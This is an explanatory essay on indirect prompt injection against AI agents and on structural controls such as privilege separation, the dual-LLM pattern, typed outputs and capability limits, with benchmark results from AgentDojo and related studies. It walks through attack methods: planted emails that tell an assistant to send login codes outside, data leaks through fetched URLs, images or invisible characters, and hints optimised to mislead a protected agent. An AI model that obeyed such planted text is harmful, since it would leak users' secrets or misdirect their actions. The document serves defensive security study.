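# Security by Design and Benchmark Evidence in Controls for AI Agents

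## Agents, injected instructions and the puzzle of a control with no measured effect

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop and acts through tools such as mail, files or a browser. The software developer Simon Willison similarly writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Much of what an agent reads, such as incoming mail and web pages, comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in it, hoping the agent will follow them.

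Broadly, developers can try to make the model better at ignoring planted text, or they can leave the model unchanged and limit what it can do. A control is a measure of the second kind, applied outside the model. Engineers can argue for a control without predicting the model's behaviour. For example, if the component that reads mail has no tool for sending it, no message can make that component send any. Yet engineers who turn on such a control and run a standard test sometimes find that the results don't change, and what they should conclude from that is less clear than it seems.

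### One request through a mail assistant

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to go through the morning's messages and list the ones that need an answer today. The program that runs the agent, called the runtime, combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request into one long text for the model. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run a tool with named arguments, such as a call to list messages with the date set to today. The model has no direct access to the mailbox, so the runtime carries out the call and appends the result, a list of senders and subject lines, to the same text. The model processes the whole text again and makes its next call, perhaps to open the third message. The runtime appends the body of that message, and the loop continues until the model writes a final answer instead of another call.

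*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes the developer's instructions and the user's request as trusted and the results of tool calls as untrusted, but the model receives both kinds of input in a single context, with only textual separators between them. A conventional program would receive them through separate interfaces. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads, and adds that the agent cannot tell from the text alone whether an adversary wrote it.

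Suppose the third message comes from an attacker. It asks an ordinary question about an invoice, followed by a paragraph instructing AI assistants to send the latest login code in the mailbox to an outside address before completing the summary. The paragraph has no effect until the runtime returns the body of the message, which places the paragraph in the model's input, a little below the user's request. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it next outputs a call to send mail to the attacker's address. The runtime executes the call because it is well formed and the agent is allowed to use that tool. The user still gets the summary and may notice nothing.

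In indirect prompt injection, text in material the agent reads makes it act for the attacker. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most people thought of prompt injection as something a malicious user typed into a chat window. In their attack, the user is innocent and the attacker has no access to the system. They built a mock assistant that could read and send mail and look up contacts, and showed that a planted message could make it forward that message to the user's contacts, spreading it from mailbox to mailbox like a computer worm. Because they ran the assistant on prepared content, their work shows that the attack is possible but doesn't estimate how often it works.

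Attacks don't always add an action, such as sending an extra email. Ma and colleagues distinguish attacks that invoke a tool the user never asked for from attacks that corrupt the arguments of a legitimate call, as when the user wants a bill paid and the planted text supplies a different account number. Other attacks involve no harmful tool call. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, to give false summaries of its search results. A mail assistant could similarly fail its user by leaving a bank's fraud warning out of a summary.

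### Defences inside the model and controls outside it

Most early defences depend on how a model interprets the text. Developers can train the model to follow the user's request over instructions in retrieved data. They can mark returned text with special delimiters and tell the model to treat anything between them only as data, or repeat the user's request after every tool result to keep it prominent. They can also put a classifier, usually a smaller model, in front of the agent to discard text that looks like an injection. Although the classifier is separate from the agent's model, it belongs with the inside defences because it also relies on a trained model to recognise hostile text, and an attacker can get past it by finding a wording it misses.

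Controls act on the tool call or on the data, after the model has produced its output. The runtime might offer no sending tool for this task, refuse any recipient outside the address book, or keep text from the third message out of the recipient field. These rules don't depend on recognising an injection, but, as Ma and colleagues point out, they do need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do, and users seldom supply one.

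Not all published classifications separate defences by whether they hold whatever the model outputs. Wang and colleagues sort defences by whether they act on text, on the model or on execution. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses four families: prompting, alignment (that is, training), filtering and system-level. Ma and colleagues also have a system-level family, but they include in it models that developers have trained to ignore instructions in data. That placement is unhelpful here because a well-trained model may resist nearly every attack, but its resistance is still probabilistic.

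A control can also depend on both the model and the runtime. In one simple control, the tool filter, the model chooses the tools it needs for a task before it reads any untrusted text, and the runtime then withholds the rest. The model may choose badly and keep a dangerous tool, but text it reads later in the task cannot add another.

### Counting attacks

Tests of all these defences rely mainly on the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. The attack success rate means little without the utility figure, because an agent that gets nothing done is hard to hijack. When Li and colleagues put a classifier from the company ProtectAI in front of GPT-4o, attack success on their benchmark fell from 37.8% to 0.85%, but utility without any attack also fell, from 53.3%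 to zero. The classifier could not tell helpful instructions in the agent's surroundings from malicious ones.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built AgentDojo, the benchmark behind much of this work, at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings in which an assistant might work. Each setting has its own tools, user tasks and attacker goals, and a security case pairs one user task with one attacker goal from the same setting.

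| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In a typical Workspace case, the user wants to know how many appointments there are on a given day, and the attacker wants a security code sent to an outside address. The benchmark places the attacker's text where the agent will come across it, such as in a calendar entry, and lets the agent run. Ordinary code then determines whether the user's task succeeded by comparing the simulated mailbox, calendar and drive with their earlier state and, where the task calls for an answer, checking the one the agent gave. A separate piece of code does the same for the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues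 avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. *SecOPD* (2026) notes that the user and the attacker can both succeed, as when an assistant summarises the mail and also leaks the code.

An agent can have a low attack success rate without being good at resisting attacks. AgentDojo's standard attack text, a message saying that another task must be done first, succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it addressed both the model and the user by the right name. But one of the attacker's goals in the travel tasks had a success rate of zero. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and send out the user's personal details, and GPT-4o often did only one of the two, which the benchmark counts as a failed attack. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, probably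 because weak models often fail at the attacker's task, as they do at the user's.

AgentDojo and its standard attack text have been public since 2024, and the models in its first results are now several generations old. Li and colleagues think developers have probably since trained newer models, such as the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, on widely used attack wordings like this one, so a good score today may partly reflect familiarity with the test.

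The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025) repaired faulty tasks in AgentDojo, added a setting where the agent has a command line, and contributed attacker goals involving mass data theft, which the original project then adopted. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of tests, also includes *AgentDojo*. The benchmark's current version, 1.2.1, has 949 security cases, and all the growth is in Workspace, which went from 240 to 560. Papers that report "AgentDojo results" may therefore cover rather different mixtures of attacks.

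Newer benchmarks address weaknesses in the tasks themselves. Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks that require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. On the other 91, a defence can fix the plan at the start and lose almost nothing, so defences that work this way look better than they should. Their benchmark, AgentDyn, keeps AgentDojo's framework and adds 60 tasks and 560 security cases. Every new task requires replanning and includes some outside instruction that the agent should follow. The new tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Wang and colleagues built AgentPI to address a similar problem. AutoDojo keeps the existing tasks but replaces the fixed attack texts with a search for wordings that work against the particular agent and defence being tested.

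### The puzzle

In a hypothetical case, a company runs its mail assistant as two components, a reader that opens and summarizes messages and a coordinator that talks to the user and acts on the summaries. Both can send mail. An engineer proposes removing the reader's sending tool, arguing that the component most exposed to strangers should not be able to write to them. A small drawback is that the reader, which used to acknowledge meeting invitations as it opened them, would have to pass them to the coordinator.

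The company tests the idea with 100 planted emails, each written to get a login code sent to an outside address. All 100 attacks fail under both the old arrangement and the new one. Should the company keep the control?

A perfect control would have produced the same result, so the result doesn't support one engineer's view that the control does nothing and should go. Let *p* be the probability that a planted email makes the reader issue the harmful call, and *b* the probability that such a call still gets through once the control is in place. Considering only this route, attack success is *p* without the control and *p* × *b* with it, so the control reduces attack success by *p*(1 − *b*). If *p* is zero for these emails, the reduction is zero whatever the value of *b*, even if the control is perfect and *b* is zero. The reader never tried to call the sending tool, so the tool's absence made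 no difference. The company has measured only *p*, for one model under one set of instructions and against 100 particular texts.

That *p* may change. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo under the default instructions. However, it had often put off financial actions when it lacked details, and a developer who tells the agent to stop asking questions removes that accidental protection. Attackers can also improve their texts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) that attacks written for one model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best standard attack. Neither a new prompt nor a better attack text restores the sending tool that was removed from the reader.

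The test is still worth running, although a second engineer considers it superfluous because a reader without a sending tool is obviously safer than one with it. The engineer is right about the reader, provided the tool really is gone. But the company wants to keep login codes from leaving, and the reader's summaries go to the coordinator, which can still send mail. If the planted instruction survives in a summary, the coordinator can make the harmful call. The reader may also have other ways to send data out. Greshake and colleagues observed that an agent able to fetch web addresses can carry data out in the request itself, even though fetching a page looks like reading. A falsified summary can also do harm without any data leaving.

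AgentDojo gives some idea of how much a restriction on tools can leave open. Debenedetti and colleagues tested the tool filter with GPT-4o and reduced attack success to 7.5%, a large improvement. In 17% of their security cases, however, the tools required for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack, so even a perfect choice of tools would have left the attacker with everything needed. For example, an assistant asked to reply to a message must be able to both read and send. The second engineer would need to show that the company's system has no such overlap, and that nothing harmful passes from the reader to the coordinator. The 100 failed attacks cannot establish either point, because the company recorded only whether a login code was sent out.

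## What a security argument by design claims

A design argument is an argument from a system's structure that a harm cannot occur, whatever the model outputs. The engineer who thinks the mail assistant is obviously safer when the reader has no tool for sending mail is making such an argument. People usually state it in one sentence, as "the reader can't send mail, so it can't leak anything", but the full argument has five premises.

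1. Routes: the harm can come about only through certain actions.
2. Mediation: every such action passes the control.
3. Tampering: the attacker can alter neither the control nor the facts it decides on.
4. Policy: the rules by which the control allows or refuses an action forbid the harmful ones.
5. Code: the code does what the design says.

If all five are true, the harm cannot happen. It would require one of the listed actions, and that action would have to go through the control. The control is intact, has correct facts, and applies rules that forbid the action, so working code would refuse it. This conclusion does not depend on what the model is likely to do, and it holds even if an attacker dictates every word the model produces. In the earlier formula, where attack success is *p* × *b*, the argument sets *b* to zero and leaves *p* open.

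*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats the model as an operating system treats an untrusted program. It makes any guarantee conditional on the policy, on full mediation, and on the "trusted computing base", the set of components whose failure would break the guarantee, working correctly. The model is outside that set and could attack the control, so the control has to withstand anything the model might send it.

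### The five premises in the mail assistant

If the harm is "the reader sends a message", a programmer could check the premises in an afternoon. There is one relevant action, the runtime carries out all of the reader's calls, the runtime's list of tools has no sending tool, and incoming mail can't edit that list. But the company wants login codes to stay inside, and the coordinator can still send them out.

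Suppose it therefore adds a gate that checks the calls of both components and lets mail go only to people in the user's address book. Each premise now takes some work to establish. Besides sending mail, the assistant could leak the code by fetching a web address or by inviting an outsider to a calendar event with the code in its description. A plug-in with its own connection to the mail server may bypass the gate. If the assistant saves every new correspondent as a contact, an attacker can get into the address book by writing once, without tampering with the gate. The attacker might also be a supplier already in the address book, in which case the policy permits the theft. And a bug might make the gate check only the main recipient and not the people copied.

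If any one of these gaps is open, the company can no longer justify saying that a login code leak is impossible, although the gap doesn't mean that a leak will happen.

The policy premise is especially hard to settle because inspecting the system does not reveal the right policy. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, point out that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who authorised it and why. For example, identical calls to delete a file may be cleanup the user asked for or sabotage by an attacker. To tell them apart, a control would need the user's request, the task history, the agent's memory, the state of its surroundings, and a record of which sources have been authenticated and what each may access. It would also need to know which input caused the call. Siu and colleagues represent that last requirement with an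 "oracle", an idealised function that always gives the right answer, because a real system would have to infer the cause from the workings of a neural network. Actual policies use cruder facts, such as whether an address is in a list, so they refuse some legitimate actions or allow some harmful ones.

### Where the premises come from

Most of this reasoning dates from the 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) assumed that one of those people was hostile and could run any program. The model in an agent today is in roughly the same position as that program.

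Anderson's solution was a component called the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user running it may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, which corresponds to the tampering premise. The system must always invoke it, which is the mediation premise. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, which supports the code premise. In the supporting volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson states this last requirement more strictly, saying that the mechanism must be "capable of being proved to be correct".

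Anderson showed how these requirements work together by applying them to a commercial operating system, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the check was not always in force. If the operating system counted as part of the monitor, the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. A developer who exempts an agent's plug-ins from checking faces the same choice between putting them behind the control and verifying them as part of it.

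The reference monitor enforces whatever access list it is given. It does not establish that the list is right, or that harm can come only through the accesses it lists. Anderson also assumed that the system identified its users correctly, that someone guarded the building and the communication lines, and that the hardware worked.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, several of which bear on these premises. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, because a mistake that opens an unwanted path won't show up in normal use. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses any access that no one has explicitly permitted. This gives the routes premise some protection, since a tool the designers overlooked starts out blocked.

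Least privilege means giving each program and user only the permissions the job requires. A component with fewer permissions has fewer routes to harm and needs fewer policy rules. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, removing a permission leaves every previously blocked action blocked, provided the enforcement is correct and doesn't change. Retraining a model lacks this advantage, because the retrained model may resist one attack better and another worse.

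Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, whose job is known in advance. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project saying that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions have to change, but by now the agent's context contains text from strangers, which could influence any model that works out the new permissions. Starting again with an empty context is secure, but the agent loses everything it had learned.

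Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity rules restrict which programs may change which data. They assign each program *s* and each piece of data *o* an integrity level, *I*(*s*) and *I*(*o*), where a higher level means more trustworthy. In the strict version, a program may read data only if *I*(*s*) ≤ *I*(*o*), and may modify data only if *I*(*o*) ≤ *I*(*s*). Whatever a program reads is therefore at least as trustworthy as anything it writes, so no chain of programs can move untrustworthy material to a higher level. But the strict version would be useless for a mail assistant, because a trusted assistant could never open a stranger's message.

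A second version, called the low-water mark, allows the reading but lowers the program's level to the minimum of *I*(*s*) and *I*(*o*). *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. A model that has read untrusted text drops to the level of that text and can no longer authorise a sensitive action such as a payment. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends much the same rule, that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes information from that party. The rule came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. But the level never rises again by itself, so an assistant that reads one stranger's message in the morning loses its sensitive tools for the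 rest of the session.

Biba's rules supply a policy and also help support the tampering premise, since they would stop a stranger's mail from adding names to a trusted address book. They depend on correct initial integrity levels. Narisetty and colleagues note that labelling schemes generally treat the user's own input as trusted, but a user can be tricked into pasting in an attacker's text.

### Why databases could separate instructions from data

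Engineers have fixed a similar problem before. Many websites query databases in a language called SQL, and early ones built the queries by joining pieces of text. To look up a customer, the program pasted whatever the visitor had typed as a surname into a fixed query and sent the result to the database. This allowed an attack called SQL injection, in which a visitor could end the surname early by typing a quotation mark, then add more SQL that the database would run as a command.

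Parameterised queries solved the problem, which filters for suspicious input did not. The program first sends the query with an empty slot where the surname belongs. The database's parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a query, determines what the command is. The program supplies the surname only after that. The surname goes into the slot as a value and never reaches the parser, so nothing the visitor types can change the structure of the command. This is a design argument with the usual premises. The mediation premise, for example, fails if a programmer still builds even one query by joining text.

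A prompt with a slot for the email doesn't have the same effect, because the model has no separate stage that fixes the command before the email arrives. As David C explains, the model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, and only predicts the next token, or piece of text, from all the text so far. Narisetty and colleagues trace the difference to SQL's grammar, which a parser can use to separate code from data. Natural language has no such grammar. "Please forward this to the accounts team" has the same form whether the user or a stranger wrote it.

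Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the vectors a model uses to represent text and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. The observer can always guess correctly only if the distributions don't overlap. They clearly do overlap at the model's input, because the word "send" starts with the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, the vectors also reflect the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there without proving it. Their result rules out only perfect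 separation, so the error rate could still be very low. It does not apply to systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool may run.

A tool call has a fixed form, with the name of a tool and named arguments, so ordinary code can read it reliably. An email has no grammar that separates instructions from information, but a control can check the recipient of an outgoing message without interpreting the email that led to it.

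Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. A false account number on an invoice is data, and an agent that follows no planted instruction can still send money to that account. Separation could also be too strict, because agents often have to follow instructions they find while working, such as those in a tool's documentation.

### Claims that resemble a design argument

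"This defence fails 1% of the time" is a statistical claim. It describes performance on a particular collection of attacks, but an attacker can use others or try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded, on which attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so repetition helped the attackers a great deal, but less than it would have with independent attempts.

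Anderson had a related objection to "tiger teams", groups that test a system by trying to break into it. A team can find a flaw by breaking in, but if it fails, the state of the system's security is still unknown. Unlike design arguments, statistical evidence can cover harms that involve no tool call, such as a misleading summary.

A rule written only in the prompt, such as "never send mail to outside addresses", relies on the model to obey it, and the same model reads the attacker's text. A control could enforce the same rule by checking each call in a separate component. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as good engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. Training the rule into the model doesn't create one either, because trained resistance is probabilistic.

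A classifier at the boundary comes closer to supporting a security argument by design. If a second model examines every tool call before the runtime carries it out, the mediation premise may be true, but the policy premise is still a problem. The classifier can miss things, as a filter on incoming text can, and Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor that is right 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to look for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also notes that such a monitor has no exact specification of what it should allow and refuse, so there is nothing to prove it correct against.

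### How well supported an argument is

Two design arguments can have the same five premises but very different support. The table shows four grades of support for an example claim, that the reader sends no mail.

| Support | What the company has | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informal pattern | A diagram in which the reader has no sending tool | Any premise, including one nobody wrote down |
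| Proof on paper | A mathematical description of the runtime, and a proof about it | A slip in the proof, or a mismatch between the description and the real system |
| Machine-checked proof | The same proof in a form that software checks step by step | A mismatch between the description and the real system |
| Proof that covers the running code | A further proof that the program matches the description | Routes missing from the description, a bad policy, or faults in whatever lies beneath the code |

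The proof on paper is short in this case. Let *T* be the set of tools the reader has. At each step the model outputs text, and the runtime carries it out if it is a valid call to a tool in *T* and otherwise ignores it. At the start the reader has sent no mail. If it has sent none after *n* steps, it has sent none after *n* + 1, because no tool in *T* sends mail. By induction it never sends any, whatever text the model outputs. Researchers have used the same general method to prove harder properties of agents, such as noninterference, which means that what an observer sees does not depend on the secret data.

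The proof assumes that no tool in *T* sends mail. Suppose the tool that opens messages also sends a read receipt when a sender asks for one. Then the assumption is false, and the proof, though still valid, does not apply to the real system. Machine-checking the proof would not reveal the problem.

Anderson therefore wanted certification to require both a proof that the model of the system was secure and a demonstration that the system as built matched the model. The second requirement extended to the compiler, which turns the programmers' code into machine instructions. Someone had to certify that the compiler had no hidden entrances, or check its output independently.

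Some parts of a security argument can also be better supported than others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds that recent systems can enforce a formal policy strictly, but that the methods for turning a user's request into such a policy typically rely on a language model whose output nobody validates. In the mail assistant, a proof covering every line of the gate's code would establish that mail goes only to people in the address book, but the company would still have to decide whether the supplier should be in it.

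## Privilege separation and capability restriction

Privilege separation splits an agent so that the part that reads untrusted text lacks the dangerous tools. In the company's mail assistant, the reader cannot send mail, but it writes summaries for a coordinator that can. The strength of this separation depends mostly on what the reader is allowed to pass on. Capability restriction limits which tools, arguments or resources an undivided agent may use for a given task.

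### The dual-LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a split in which the acting part never sees the summary. The design has two language models (LLMs) and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. The controller runs the tools and keeps their results in named variables, and the privileged model sees only the names.

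Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email, to be stored as VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name.
4. The privileged model asks for the quarantined model to summarise VAR1.
5. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt, runs the quarantined model on it and stores the answer as VAR2. It tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
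6. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text on the screen.

An instruction planted in the email can falsify the summary but cannot add a tool call, because the privileged model reads nothing that an attacker wrote or influenced. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

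The argument fails if the controller ever lets a variable's contents into the privileged model's input. Willison worried that developers would make this mistake as they added features, and called the proposal "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build. Data can also leave through the user's screen. An image's web address can contain private data, and merely displaying the image sends that data, so Willison would restrict links and images to approved addresses. Even plain text might persuade the user to paste a block of encoded data into an attacker's website.

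The pattern also leaves the arguments of tool calls open to manipulation. If the user wants a file sent to the address given in an email, the quarantined model extracts the address and the privileged model uses it as the recipient without seeing it. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can't add a tool call but can change the recipient. CaMeL, a later design from Google DeepMind, addresses the problem by tracking where each value came from.

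### Six patterns and what they forbid

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes Willison's design along with five others. All six patterns share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern limits the tasks an agent can perform in return for security.

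| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice, if the attacker can influence the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model may not add tool calls after it has started reading untrusted data | Change the content that goes into the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document may not use harmful tools or pass on unchecked text | Get that one document misclassified |
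| Dual LLM | The model with tools may not read untrusted data, and the model that reads it has no tools | Falsify the values that pass through unseen |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, and untrusted data may not alter it | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The model that writes the answer may not see the user's original prompt | Influence the query that the system derived from the prompt |

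Context minimisation deals with a hostile user, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the original wording before a model writes the reply.

In the map-reduce example, an agent must find this month's invoices and mail them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no. A malicious file can be counted as an invoice, but its author could have achieved that by writing a real invoice.

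Plan-then-execute gives weaker protection, and its strength depends on how precise the plan is. If the user wants today's schedule sent to the boss, the plan can fix the boss's address in advance. A hostile calendar entry can then change the message's body but not its recipient. A plan that fixes only the tools gives an attacker more options. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to a search command and a move command. Planted text could still cause the assistant to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

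A fixed plan would probably reduce a mail and calendar assistant's usefulness only slightly, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. The content of those actions is harder to protect. When the user replies to an attacker's email, hidden text in the email could make the assistant look up additional sensitive information and encode it in the reply as invisible characters. Under the dual-LLM pattern, a quarantined model that drafts the reply could hide any sensitive data it had received in the same way. Asking the user to approve each message would stop many attacks, but even a careful user might miss invisible characters.

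### Why a number is safer than a sentence

Strict separation is impractical when the acting model must make a decision based on what a stranger wrote. An assistant arranging a meeting, for example, has to know which times the other person suggested. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the quarantined model pass on such information only as whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, or choices from a list the developer wrote in advance.

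Before the quarantined model reads any untrusted text, the developer defines the meaning of each value it can return. In one shopping agent, the model reads a product review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. A hostile reviewer may be able to raise a score from 2 to 9, but cannot use the score to send the agent a request. A free-text field could contain a request, and the acting model might follow it.

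A date is safe to pass to the acting model only if its form is restricted. A text field labelled "date" could hold a whole sentence, so the calendar agent accepts only time slots from a preset list. Jacob and colleagues also keep lists of values short, because an attacker could encode a message to the acting model in a long series of numbers.

In the original version of the paper, this defence reduced attack success to zero in all three test applications. With the defence, the shopping agent's utility rose from 21.8% to 22.4% and the calendar agent's from 90% to 91%, but the bug-fixing agent's fell from 49.7% to 14.6%. Bug reports explain problems in ordinary prose, and most of that explanation was lost.

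Jacob and colleagues have since redesigned the bug-fixing agent. The quarantined model now reads the report and returns a bug category, an estimate of the size of the fix, and a list of suspicious code locations, each given by file and line numbers. A planner that has never seen the report writes three possible plans in plain language. A judge model that has seen the report picks one, but returns only the plan's number. The acting model can safely read the chosen plan because no model that the attacker could have influenced wrote any of it.

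Restricting data types doesn't ensure that the values are true. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks based on social media sentiment. An attacker could mislead it by posting a flood of negative messages. They classify this as misinformation rather than prompt injection, although the owner of the stocks can lose money from either.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could learn about outside software through a strictly formatted description, with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubted that this was safe, because an attacker could invent a method name that reads as a command.

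### An experiment with free text between two agents

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested a split much like the company's, in which the acting part does read the summaries. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents with many tools. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public Microsoft challenge in which contestants tried to make a mail assistant send unauthorised messages. Cheng and Tsao took the 41,173 of 461,640 submissions that had succeeded in the first phase and removed duplicates, leaving 22,899 texts. They tried all of these on a single undefended agent running GPT-5 mini, and 649 (2.83%) succeeded.

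They then ran those 649 texts against three defended versions. The first used isolation: a reader agent could only store a summary, while an actor agent could fetch the summary and send mail but never saw the original message. The second kept a single agent but made it produce structured output, with separate fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. The third combined the two. Attacks succeeded 92 times (14.18%) with structured output alone, twice (0.31%) with isolation alone, and never with both.

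The attack success rate against the undefended agent is 100% on this pool because Cheng and Tsao chose only texts that had succeeded against it, 649 in all. Models vary from run to run, so some of these texts might fail against the same agent a second time, and the paper reports no such rerun. Chance may therefore explain part of each drop from 649. It is less likely to explain the gap between 92 and 2, since both figures come from new runs on the same texts.

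Cheng and Tsao did not test the other 22,250 texts against the defended versions. They convert the 2 successes into a rate of 0.009% over the full collection, which assumes that every text that failed against the single agent would also fail against the pair. That assumption is plausible but untested. They also report no figures for utility, meaning how well the two agents did their ordinary work.

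Cheng and Tsao call the defence structural. This is true of the reader agent, because no text can give it a sending tool. But the actor has that tool, and in the full pipeline 63.7% of the summaries it could read contained injected content. A filter checked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and familiar attack phrases, but it only recorded matches and let every summary through. The zero result therefore depended on how the actor's model responded to the summaries. Cheng and Tsao think summarising removed the persuasive wording. They didn't test attacks written to survive a summary, and they note that the defence would weaken if attackers learned to write them.

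### Recovering lost utility

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) also lets free text across the boundary, but very little of it. An Explore Agent reads everything but cannot act. At each step it can send a hint to a Safe Agent, which acts without ever seeing the untrusted text. The hint is limited to 100 characters in most of the tests and 200 on AgentDojo. The Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has done so far, so the hint can leave out anything the Safe Agent already knows. Unlike restricted types, this design doesn't require developers to create a new set of fields for each application.

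Hu and colleagues compared Twin Agent with undefended agents on AgentDojo, DecodingTrust-Agent (a set of business and finance tasks) and SWE-bench (a collection of real software bugs). They added attacks to the SWE-bench bug reports.

| Test | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, Twin Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with attacks | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
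| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

A strict split with no communication fixed none of the SWE-bench bugs, so the hints made a large difference. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a loss that is not apparent from the benchmark average. On SWE-bench, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

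Hu and colleagues describe Twin Agent as secure by design but say that it has no formal guarantee. Its security is a statistical claim about current models, because it depends on how hard it is to hijack a strong model with a very short text, especially one that must also get past a detector. In a stronger test, they optimised hints to mislead the Safe Agent and planted instructions telling the Explore Agent to copy those hints. The Explore Agent copied them every time, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). When they reran those 11 cases five times each, none of the 55 attempts succeeded. Attacks chosen because they worked once can evidently do much worse when repeated, which is the concern about Cheng and Tsao's pool.

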